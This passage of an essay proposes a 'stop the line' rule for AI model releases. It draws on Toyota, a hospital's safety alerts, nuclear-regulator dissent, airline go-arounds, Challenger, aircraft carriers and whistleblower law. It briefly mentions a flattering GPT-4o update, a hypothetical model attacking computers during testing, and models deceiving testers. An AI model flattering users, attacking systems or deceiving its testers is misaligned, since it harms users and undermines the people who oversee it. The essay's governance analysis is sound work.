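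A Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that the delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the workstations in step if the line stops. A lab could use its release gates as fixed positions. If a tester reports a fault two weeks before a gate, the team can keep working while somebody investigates, and the launch is delayed only if the fault is still unresolved at the gate.

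Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to Schifferes' 2007 BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled similar cords twice a week. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing* gives a much higher figure for Toyota in Kentucky, 5,000 pulls a day, which comes from the plant's virtual tour. The two sources may be counting different things, so the true rate is uncertain, but by either count Toyota's workers pulled the cord routinely.

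Liker and Meier advise companies not to install the cords until they have people free to respond when someone pulls one. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

### A hospital version

In 2002, after its leaders had visited Toyota in Japan, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle introduced Patient Safety Alerts, which staff call when they see a threat to a patient. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) says that anyone who sees a dangerous situation must halt the work and report it. The hospital's history, Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, describes a fear that mistakes were so common in medicine that "we would never get the line started again".

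The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, got his senior colleagues to promise to drop what they were doing and respond to alerts in person. An executive who thought an alert unjustified could not dismiss it alone. The disagreement went to Cathie Furman, the head of quality, and then to Kaplan if she was unsure. In one early case, a nurse held off starting chemotherapy because the patient had not had two required tests. The doctor verbally abused her over the telephone for reporting him. The chief of cancer services then called an alert about the doctor, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated.

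At first, only significant near misses or harm qualified for an alert. Staff and executives argued so long about what was significant that repairs were delayed. In November 2004 a patient, Mary McClinton, died after a technician filled a syringe with clear antiseptic from a bowl that looked just like the bowl of dye beside it. Some people had seen that arrangement earlier and wondered whether it was safe, but had taken it no further. It probably wouldn't have qualified for an alert anyway, because it was neither a near miss nor a harm.

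Three months later the hospital began accepting any concern about a patient's safety and sorting the alerts by severity. About 1% are red, the most serious, 8% are orange and the rest are yellow. Since 2007 executives have had to present every red alert to a board committee, and only the board can close one. Staff had called more than 15,000 alerts by about 2010, and the hospital kept running. *Safety Crusade* is an admiring account with no comparison hospital, so it is better evidence that the system is workable than of how many lives it saved.

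### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

Some technical objections take much longer to assess than a report of a loose seatbelt or a missing test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, gives staff two formal ways to disagree with it. They can refuse to concur with a draft while colleagues are reviewing it, or file a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has taken a position.

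Under the NRC's directive on its *Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), dissenters should talk to their managers first. If that fails, they submit a form explaining the disagreement, how much it matters for safety and what could happen if the agency keeps its position. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. If the dissenter supplies a list of names, one member comes from it. The chair cannot be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel must disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. Its report goes to a senior manager, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who can reject the report. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal. Managers must not retaliate, and they should consider recognising people whose dissent made a valuable contribution or encouraged others to speak up.

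Filing an opinion doesn't suspend the decision, and the dissenter must still do any work that follows from it. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's owner asked to keep the reactor running with only the other generator, first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. The 2023 directive aims for a decision on a differing opinion within 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. On that timetable, a 62-day permission would expire about four months before the dissenters got an answer.

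*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for reviewing a dissent to between 11 and 21 business days. The agency now ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of the faster procedure, both on draft documents, took an average of 7.5 business days. They show that a technical regulator can settle some disputes in under two weeks, but two trials are too few to establish that quick reviews are as careful as slow ones.

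### A draft rule for AI releases

The draft below combines these arrangements for an AI lab. The time limits are judgements, and a lab could reasonably choose others.

1. Any employee or contractor who builds, tests or secures a model may call a stop. They need nobody's permission.
2. The caller must have a specific reason to think that the release could lead to serious harm, that the model lacks a safeguard required by the lab's safety framework, or that someone has skipped, mishandled or misreported a safety test. The harm need not be certain or imminent.
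3. The caller contacts the duty reviewer, a senior safety specialist who is on call at all hours and can block a release. Before a release gate, work continues as far as the gate. If a release is already under way, the duty reviewer halts it at once.
4. A stop covers release outside the lab. The duty reviewer extends it to internal deployment or further training if the same danger exists there.
5. Three reviewers decide within 72 hours of the call. The caller chooses one and the head of safety another, and the chair comes from outside the product's chain of command. None of them has pay that depends on the launch. Any further calls about the same model join the review in progress.
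6. The release may go ahead once two of the three reviewers find in writing that the concern is mistaken or that the team has dealt with it. Otherwise the stop continues, and the reviewers state what evidence would end it and meet again within 14 days.
7. Only the chief executive may overrule the reviewers, and must send written reasons to the board and the caller.
8. The reviewers complete a decision record before the stop ends.
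9. Nobody may retaliate against a caller, even one who was wrong. Nobody may call a second stop over the same concern without significant new information.

The grounds in clause 2 rest partly on promises labs have already made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the components of labs' published frameworks. Clause 2 still would not have helped the testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, who could not say what was wrong with it. A lab could handle vague unease with something like Virginia Mason's yellow alerts. Any tester could file a query, which would not pause the release but would need a written answer before anyone signed at the gate. Having to answer the GPT-4o testers might have led OpenAI to notice that it had no test for flattery.

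Clause 4 leaves internal deployment and training alone by default because halting them is expensive and often unnecessary. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the lab has no reason to interrupt the training of its successor. But if a model attacks other computers during testing, withholding it from the public does little good, and the stop may need to cover internal deployment and training too. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach is a precedent for a stop this broad. As on a rig, the halt has to be orderly. Engineers should save the state of a training run and keep monitoring on. Where customers already depend on a model, the lab should usually return them to the previous version instead of cutting them off.

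The 72-hour limit applies to the reviewers, not the caller. Under clause 6, a stop stays in force if the reviewers don't reach a decision in time. If it lapsed instead, a manager who wanted the launch could wait out the three days. The clause also gives the lab a strong reason to find good reviewers and free them from other work. Three days is enough to rerun many tests and read the results, but probably too short to investigate a subtle problem, for which the reviewers can use the 14-day extension.

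Someone who calls a stop needs only a specific reason. The burden of proof then shifts to the team that wants to launch, which must satisfy two reviewers that it has answered the concern. The team doesn't have to show that the model is safe in every respect, which nobody could do. Suppose a tester finds that disguised requests get past the model's refusals on biological weapons. The team could show that the answers were harmless, or add a filter and repeat the test. Sometimes no test will settle the dispute, because the danger lies in what the model can do and people disagree about how much risk to accept. The reviewers should then say so, and the chief executive must either lift the stop openly or leave it in place.

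The decision record is a dated note of the evidence, probabilities and reasons behind the decision, written before anyone knows the outcome. For a stop, it should include the time of the call, the caller's concern, the tests the reviewers ran, each reviewer's estimate of the chance of serious harm with and without the stop, any dissent, and the cost of the delay. The lab should write one for every call, including those the reviewers reject within an hour. The caller should be able to read it and correct mistakes in how it describes the concern.

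### Many people with a veto

The main objection to a rule like this is that somebody will always be worried. Suppose 1,000 people can stop a release, and each has a 0.1% chance of stopping a sound one by mistake. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A lab with ten such releases a year should expect about ten mistaken calls. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and independence is a pessimistic assumption, because colleagues who look at the same test results tend to misread them together. If all 1,000 were always right or wrong together, the chance of any mistaken call on a release would fall to 0.1%. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten formal dissents or fewer, but its dissent procedure is demanding and doesn't stop anything, so staff may use it less than they would use a real stop.

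One remedy is to require two people, deciding independently, to call a stop. This cuts the chance of a false stop from 63% to 26%, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss. If only five people have seen a worrying result, and each has a 30% chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one acts is 83%, while the chance that at least two do is only 47%. If only one tester has seen it, that tester can't stop the release without persuading a colleague to join in.

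The draft keeps the single caller and limits how long a mistake can last. The expected delay to a sound release is at most

n × f × (t + u × T)

where n is the number of people who can call a stop, f the chance that each does so by mistake, t the length of the first pause, u the chance that reviewers wrongly uphold a mistaken call, and T the length of the longer stop that follows. With 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance each, a three-day pause, a 5% chance of a wrong decision and a longer stop of 60 days, the expected delay comes to 1 × (3 + 3), or six days. It is a maximum because concerns raised before a gate may cost no time and because simultaneous calls share one review.

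The table compares the three rules using these figures and two assumptions: a false stop lasts 60 days if nobody reviews it, and reviewers mistakenly clear one in ten real dangers.

| Rule | Chance that a mistake stops a sound release | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Expected delay to a sound release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's veto | 63% | 83% | 38 days |
| Two-person rule | 26% | 47% | 16 days |
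| Three-day pause, then review | 63%, usually for three days or less | 75% | At most 6 days |

On these numbers, the short pause is by far the best of the three, but it depends on competent reviewers. A lab that chose reviewers by who was free would lose most of the benefit. If reviewers upheld 20% of mistaken calls, the expected delay would rise to 15 days, about the same as under the two-person rule. If they cleared half of the real dangers, the chance of stopping a dangerous release would drop to 42%, which is worse than under the two-person rule.

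A short pause also requires less evidence than a long one. If a day's delay costs $1 million and a serious harm would cost $1 billion, a three-day pause is worth its cost when it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing the harm. A 60-day stop would need more than a 6% chance. A tester with a specific but unproven worry may well have enough evidence to justify the three-day pause but not the 60-day stop, so the draft sets a low bar for calling a pause and has the reviewers weigh the evidence before a long stop.

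Staff could also misuse the rule deliberately. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their labs to stop releasing their most powerful models. Twenty such employees at one lab could hold back a sound model for 60 days by taking turns calling three-day stops. Clauses 5 and 9 make this harder by combining simultaneous calls and barring repeats. A determined group could still raise a new concern after each review, and the lab would have to tolerate some of this. It could shorten the reviews of weak concerns, but taking away the authority of people who call stops often would also silence the testers who find the most faults.

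## Getting people to use the authority they have

A stop rule does nothing if people see a danger and keep quiet. Airlines and industrial firms have given staff clear authority to stop a dangerous job, and surveys and flight records give some idea of how often staff don't use it.

### Pilots who land anyway

An airliner should be at the right speed, height and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in place, well before it reaches the runway. If it isn't by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, the approach counts as unstable, and airline policy requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The figure comes from earlier industry studies, which also found that up to 4% of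 all approaches are unstable. At those rates, as many as 388 of every 10,000 approaches end in a landing that breaks the airline's own rule.

Almost all landings from unstable approaches end safely, so pilots learn from experience that they can get away with them. Yet unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, according to *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), a study by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

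Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots to find out why crews carry on. Pilots who had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing were randomly assigned one of the two to describe. Both groups expected their company to support a go-around, rating its support about 5 out of 6. Only 4% to 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, and hardly any felt much company pressure to land. The groups differed most in how risky or unmanageable the approach had seemed. Pilots describing a go-around rated this 4.2 out of 6, and those describing a landing rated it 2.4. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a landing.

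Part of that gap in perceived risk was probably real, because the go-arounds happened with more wind shear and more wet or icy runways. The two groups also made up 16% and 36% of the sample, which an even random split would not produce. If pilots who had to recall a go-around abandoned the survey more often, the comparison is weaker than it looks. Even so, fear of punishment can't explain much of the behaviour of pilots who didn't expect to be punished. Most of them thought they could still rescue the approach, and afterwards they tended to agree that they had made the wrong decision.

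Airline managers knew little about how often crews complied. Of 128 surveyed, only 32% claimed to know the industry's rate, and those who gave a figure put it at 20% on average, nearly seven times too high. They put their own airlines' rate at 34%. Most managers who opened the survey never finished it, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

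Many pilots also thought the criteria for a go-around were unrealistic. They had a point, since crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that pilots will believe in, automatic warnings, a target for compliance, and a conversation without punishment after every unstable landing.

Air Canada redesigned its rule along these lines. Crews still aim to be stable at 500 feet, but they now have until 200 feet to correct the approach before they must go around. The airline's presentation, *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, reports a 74% fall in unstable approaches that continued to a landing, but the rates it lists, 1.10 before and 0.36 after, amount to a 67% fall. Some of the improvement may come from the looser limit, because a crew that stabilizes the aircraft at 300 feet no longer breaks the rule.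 A couple of other airlines privately told the Flight Safety Foundation's researchers that their crews comply almost every time. Nobody has publicly checked those claims, but if they are true, the 3% figure reflects a habit that airlines can change.

A lab could separate the goal from the limit in the same way. The goal might be to finish every dangerous-capability test a week before the release gate, and a team that missed it would get help. The limit would be a result agreed in advance, such as a minimum rate of refusing disguised requests for weapons advice. If the model fell short of that limit at the gate, the release would stop even if no one felt alarmed.

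### Workers who watch and say nothing

Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts*, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries about what they do when somebody else is taking a risk. Two-thirds of the employees worked in oil and gas services. On average, respondents saw three unsafe acts a week and stepped in 39% of the time. The rate was 62% for acts they also wrote up for their company's safety programme. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), a later account of the survey, adds that 97% of respondents worked for companies that allowed them to stop unsafe work.

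About a quarter of respondents said that when they kept quiet, it was usually because the other person would become angry or defensive, and about a fifth said it was because speaking up would make no difference. In their experience, colleagues did react defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. About a fifth of the time the person carried on anyway, and about half of the time the unsafe behaviour came back later. Together, these rates mean that a worker's intervention immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts that somebody saw, and led to lasting change in a fifth.

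These findings rely on employees' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably remember the times they spoke up better than the times they didn't. The researchers also work for the RAD Group, a consultancy that sells training, and their conclusion that workers need to learn how to intervene suits its business. One result is useful despite this conflict of interest. 82% of respondents said other people act unsafely because they don't want to make the extra effort. Only 8% gave that as the usual reason for their own unsafe acts, while 59% said they usually hadn't realised the act was unsafe. A tester who assumes that a product team is reckless will likely start an argument, when the team may not have seen the test result.

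People can be less likely to speak up when they are in a group. In Drilling Contractor (2014), Ron Ragain lists production pressure, deference to authority and the bystander effect among the forces that hold people back. The bystander effect is the tendency of each witness to leave action to the others. In the previous section's example, five testers each had a 30% chance of acting on a worrying result, which gave an 83% chance that at least one would act. If the presence of the others cut each tester's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one would act would drop to 41%. A lab can reduce this effect with little effort by making one named person responsible for following up each unexpected result.

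### How managers treat the messenger

In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors, but they had more. As Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* explains, she concluded that the number of errors a hospital detects depends both on how many its staff make and on how willing they are to report them. According to Harvard Magazine, nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

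Eight units is a small sample, and the error counts alone can't rule out that the well-led nurses really did make more mistakes. But Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, and a second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, found clear differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. Edmondson's explanation is therefore plausible, and it makes later research harder to interpret. Vogus and Sutcliffe, for instance, used reported medication errors as the outcome in a study of 1,033 nurses in 78 units. A low count in such a study may mean that care is safe or that nurses are afraid to report errors. Similarly, a lab whose testers haven't raised a concern all year can't easily tell whether they found nothing wrong or were afraid to speak up.

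Staff who expect to be penalized for speaking up are often right. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared employees who challenge existing practice with employees who speak in support of it. One of his studies covered 281 restaurants. In another, 45 business students and professionals played the manager, and in a third, 51 student teams were in charge of supplying a chain of bookshops. According to Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, managers gave the challengers lower performance ratings in all three. In the role-playing experiment, participants also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening and were less likely to take up their ideas. That experiment compared challengers with people who spoke in support, so it doesn't show how managers would have rated someone who said nothing.

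A call to stop a release is a particularly unwelcome challenge. MacMillan et al. (2020) distinguish suggestions for improvement from warnings of harm, and a call to stop is a warning that often comes without a suggestion. An open door and a friendly manager are evidently not enough to get concerns raised and heard. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, had expected employees with strong relationships to voice more concerns and their managers to listen more readily, but "neither was true". This is a reason to send calls to a duty reviewer, as the draft rule does.

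### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued by teleconference that NASA shouldn't launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. No shuttle had flown with the seals colder than 53°F, and Thiokol at first recommended against launching below that temperature.

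NASA didn't accept the recommendation. Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were "not totally conclusive", although some pointed in the wrong direction and the forecast temperature was far outside the company's experience. NASA wanted more evidence that temperature was a serious concern, and Thiokol's people left the call to confer.

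Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, describes what followed in an account on the Online Ethics Center's website. He and a colleague argued their case until the managers' looks persuaded him that it was useless to continue. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

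Thiokol later said that its engineers could not prove it was unsafe to fly below 53°F. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was fit to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't. Even if everyone had agreed with them that the data showed a 10% chance of disaster, that would not have proved the launch unsafe, and it would have gone ahead. Under the normal rule, the same 10% chance would have been enough to cancel it.

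The draft rule in the previous section puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to launch. Thiokol's experience suggests that a rule isn't enough, because the burden shifted there during a conversation, under pressure from a customer, without anyone announcing it. The chair of a release review can guard against this by reading out the question before the discussion starts: "Has the team shown that it has dealt with this concern?" Lund's case also shows why job titles offer little protection. He headed engineering and could have held to the original recommendation, but he also belonged to the management team that wanted to satisfy NASA.

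The objections also became weaker as they moved up through NASA. The commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, that ice on the launch pad made the launch unsafe. It thought they were very unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. An AI lab can send the caller's own words to whoever makes the final decision, along with any manager's summary.

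*Unsafe at any AUC* recounts the sociologist Diane Vaughan's investigation of NASA, where she described a "normalization of deviance" in which a warning sign comes to seem ordinary because nothing terrible has followed it so far. Blajev and Curtis use the same phrase for pilots who land from unstable approaches. A release team that skips tests and sees no harm could fall into the same pattern.

### What aircraft carriers do differently

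In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected, given the work they did. Their best-known paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The crews are young and change constantly, and they launch and land jets on a short, moving deck loaded with fuel and bombs.

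The aircraft carrier had a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly people worked from day to day. Even the most junior person on the flight deck had a duty to suspend flying on seeing a serious danger, without asking a superior first. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong, and often publicly congratulated one for being right. A duty is easier to act on than a permission, because a sailor who halts a landing is doing their job and nobody has to wonder about their motives.

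The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized this research in five principles, which the Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals?* lists. The right-hand column below shows how a team preparing an AI release might apply each one.

| Principle | Meaning | Practice for a release team |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small faults as signs of larger ones | Before each gate, every tester reports the strangest result they saw, even if the model passed |
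| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first convenient explanation | When a model fails a test, the team writes down two possible causes and investigates the worse one before blaming the test |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now, at the front line | The people who approve the release read samples of the model's actual output and talk to the testers |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain trouble and recover | The team rehearses a withdrawal and times how long it takes to restore the previous model |
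| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most about the problem lead | The specialist who ran the test speaks first and the most senior executive last |

The first of these practices is probably the most valuable, because it asks everybody to speak. Blajev and Curtis make a similar point about cockpits. When a pilot must call out only if something is wrong, a captain who hears nothing can't tell whether all is well, the pilot missed the problem, or the pilot was afraid of the captain. Requiring the call every time lets the captain recognize silence as a sign of trouble. At a release gate, each tester would answer "ready" or "not ready", with a reason, before the discussion began. This would record even vague unease like that of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers.

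Deferring to expertise is harder in an AI lab than on an aircraft carrier. Everyone on a flight deck can agree on who knows most about the arresting cables. In a lab, several people may have equal claims to expertise on a new model's ability to deceive its testers, and the one with the most impressive publications may not have read the test output.

### The lost tool and the bottle of champagne

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2001) includes two stories that often accompany these principles. In one, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day the sailor was commended in a ceremony on deck. In the other, a Redstone missile went out of control, and an engineer said he might have caused a short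 circuit while preparing it for launch. He had, and his admission spared the team an expensive redesign. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne.

Both men had caused the problem they reported, so their superiors could easily have punished them. The sailor's report also disrupted a whole ship's flying, and the captain praised him anyway. These are anecdotes, and they don't show how many other sailors and engineers owned up and suffered for it. But people inside an organisation learn from anecdotes. Several thousand people serve on a carrier, and a ceremony on deck shows all of them how the captain treats bad news. The engineer's colleagues were probably more impressed by who had sent the champagne than by the gift itself, which cost very little.

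### The case against relying on culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however conscientious their staff are, because small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and spread faster than people can understand them. His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators misread what was happening inside the reactor. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues similarly that accidents can happen with AI even when every part works as designed, so good test results for each part don't show that the whole is safe.

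In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan tested Perrow's pessimism against the carrier researchers' optimism. The military had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which looked like high reliability, but Sagan found a string of close calls, some made worse by backup systems meant to add safety. He also found organisations that played down close calls to protect their reputations, which made those incidents harder to learn from. A lab that has never had a disaster might have been lucky, and the people who know about its close calls might have reasons not to mention them.

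Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the carrier researchers confused reliability, which means doing the specified thing every time, with safety, which means not causing harm. An AI model that follows every instruction perfectly is reliable, but that makes it more dangerous when used by someone planning an attack. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from within the field, concedes that the original researchers studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, that may not have been typical of the whole.

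We also don't know how much the carriers' habits contributed to their record. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but over those six decades the navy also changed its aircraft, ships and training, and how much it flew. And researchers who study only successful organisations can't tell whether unsuccessful ones had the same habits.

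The practices in the table can still help despite these criticisms, but a lab shouldn't accept a culture of speaking up as a substitute for secure test environments, staged access and limits on what a model can do. Perrow's argument also supports stopping early, because a model already connected to thousands of other systems can cause trouble faster than anyone can respond. Before release, the lab can usually take its time because, unlike a pilot with limited fuel, it rarely has a physical deadline.

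### Few releases and slow feedback

An aircraft carrier's crew can launch and land aircraft dozens of times a day and finds out within seconds whether each launch or landing went well, while a lab might release ten models a year and wait months to learn whether somebody has misused one.

Small numbers make a good record nearly meaningless. Suppose that each release has the same independent chance of causing serious harm and that the lab would notice if it did. After n harmless releases in a row, the highest chance still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

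1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten harmless releases, a lab can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a release causing harm is below about 26%. To show that the chance is below 1%, it would need 299 harmless releases, which would take about 30 years. Five labs could do it in about six years by pooling their records, but only if their models were similar enough to count together. The models wouldn't stay similar enough for long, because each new generation can do things the last one could not.

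The lab therefore has to practise on something more frequent than disasters and releases. Testing a single model can produce hundreds of odd results, and the lab can record how many of them testers reported, how quickly somebody answered, and whether the answer changed anything. It can also copy the airlines' measure by recording the share of cases in which somebody called a stop after a model missed a limit agreed in advance. Without that figure, the lab would be guessing, like the airline managers who thought their crews complied ten times as often as the industry average.

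Drills would also help. A lab could plant a fault in a test report, telling only a few senior people, and see whether anyone calls a stop before the gate. It should do this sparingly and tell staff that such drills happen, or testers will suspect that every alarming result is fake. The lab should not penalize anyone for missing a planted fault, because people who expect blame hide what happened. Blajev and Curtis oppose punishment after an unstable landing for the same reason.

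Because real cases are rare, each one also has more influence. At Toyota, a team leader who snaps at a worker for pulling the cord can make up for it the same afternoon, because somebody will pull it again. An AI lab may have only one or two serious stops in a year, and everybody will hear how they went. If the first person to call a stop turns out to be wrong, thanks from the chief executive would give the next person with a doubt a reason to speak, while a manager who sulks for a month may discourage others from speaking for a long time.

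## Protecting the person who says stop

Someone who objects to a release could lose their job, and with it a large holding of shares or, if they are on a work visa, the right to stay in the country. The draft rule for AI releases forbids retaliation, meaning any adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern or using stop authority. This ban helps only if somebody can enforce it against the company.

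A tester who finds a danger in a new model could tell a manager or regulator, refuse to sign the report that clears the model for release, or, in a lab with a stop rule, halt the release. An employer that is barred from punishing the disclosure may still be free to punish the refusal or the halt.

Whistleblower law deals mainly with disclosure, and protection for refusing is much narrower. California's general whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law, and federal safety rules protect some workers who refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them. Neither protects a tester who refuses to sign off on a model that is legal but dangerous to other people. None of the laws described below gives an employee the right to halt an AI release.

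A tester who calls a stop has to tell the duty reviewer what is wrong, and that explanation is a disclosure. A law that protects reports made inside the company should therefore cover it. But the lab could argue that it punished the tester for the delay, not the disclosure, and it isn't clear how a court would respond.

### California and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't cover contractors, or a product engineer who comes across a danger by accident. The draft stop rule would let both call a stop.

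To be protected under SB 53, an employee must reasonably believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic" risk, or that it has broken the act. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Worries like those of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers would almost certainly fall short of that. Reporting a breach of the act may be easier, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A tester who reports that the lab skipped a promised test therefore has a fairly strong claim to protection. The claim is harder to make if the framework never mentioned the danger the tester found, even though that danger may be more serious.

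Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell staff about their rights, either through a permanently displayed notice or in writing each year. They must send quarterly reports to officers and directors. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff, sets out most of these duties. The duties suit a slow investigation better than a launch, which could be over before the first monthly update. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If three people ran a test, the product manager can guess who complained about the result.

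The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A worker who has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true can report it to the company or directly to an authority. If the company then dismisses the worker, it must prove it had a justified reason.

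The directive covers dangers only when they involve a breach of law. This limit matters less for the most powerful general-purpose models, because the AI Act requires their makers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a lab that released such a model without doing so could be in breach. But the company has up to three months to tell the worker what it has done about a report, and an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal under European law.

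### Reports that stay inside the company

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. It has separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most apply only when someone may have broken a rule. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this limit in an open letter, quoted by LawAI, because many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

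Even where a federal law applies, it may not protect a person who tells only their employer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a dismissed whistleblower sue for double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him from retaliation, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

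Anyone who calls a stop is reporting internally. Under this ruling, Dodd-Frank protects them only if they also go to the SEC and report something like a deception of investors.

An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies. A tester at a listed AI lab who reasonably believed that the company was misleading shareholders about a model's safety could rely on it, but would have only 180 days to complain. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the act to cover those subsidiaries.

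### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to act, would count. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the bill over SB 53 because it would protect more people for more kinds of disclosure.

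The employee would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who won would get their job back, with double back pay, interest and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection. The phrase would suit stop authority particularly badly, because a tester calls a stop on finding a danger, usually before the lab has had any chance to respond. If the lab then reviews the concern promptly and well, the tester may have reported a danger but no failure. The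 tester could argue that scheduling the release was the failure, but a conscientious lab would still have a better defence than a careless one. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the phrase and protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful, which the bill doesn't do.

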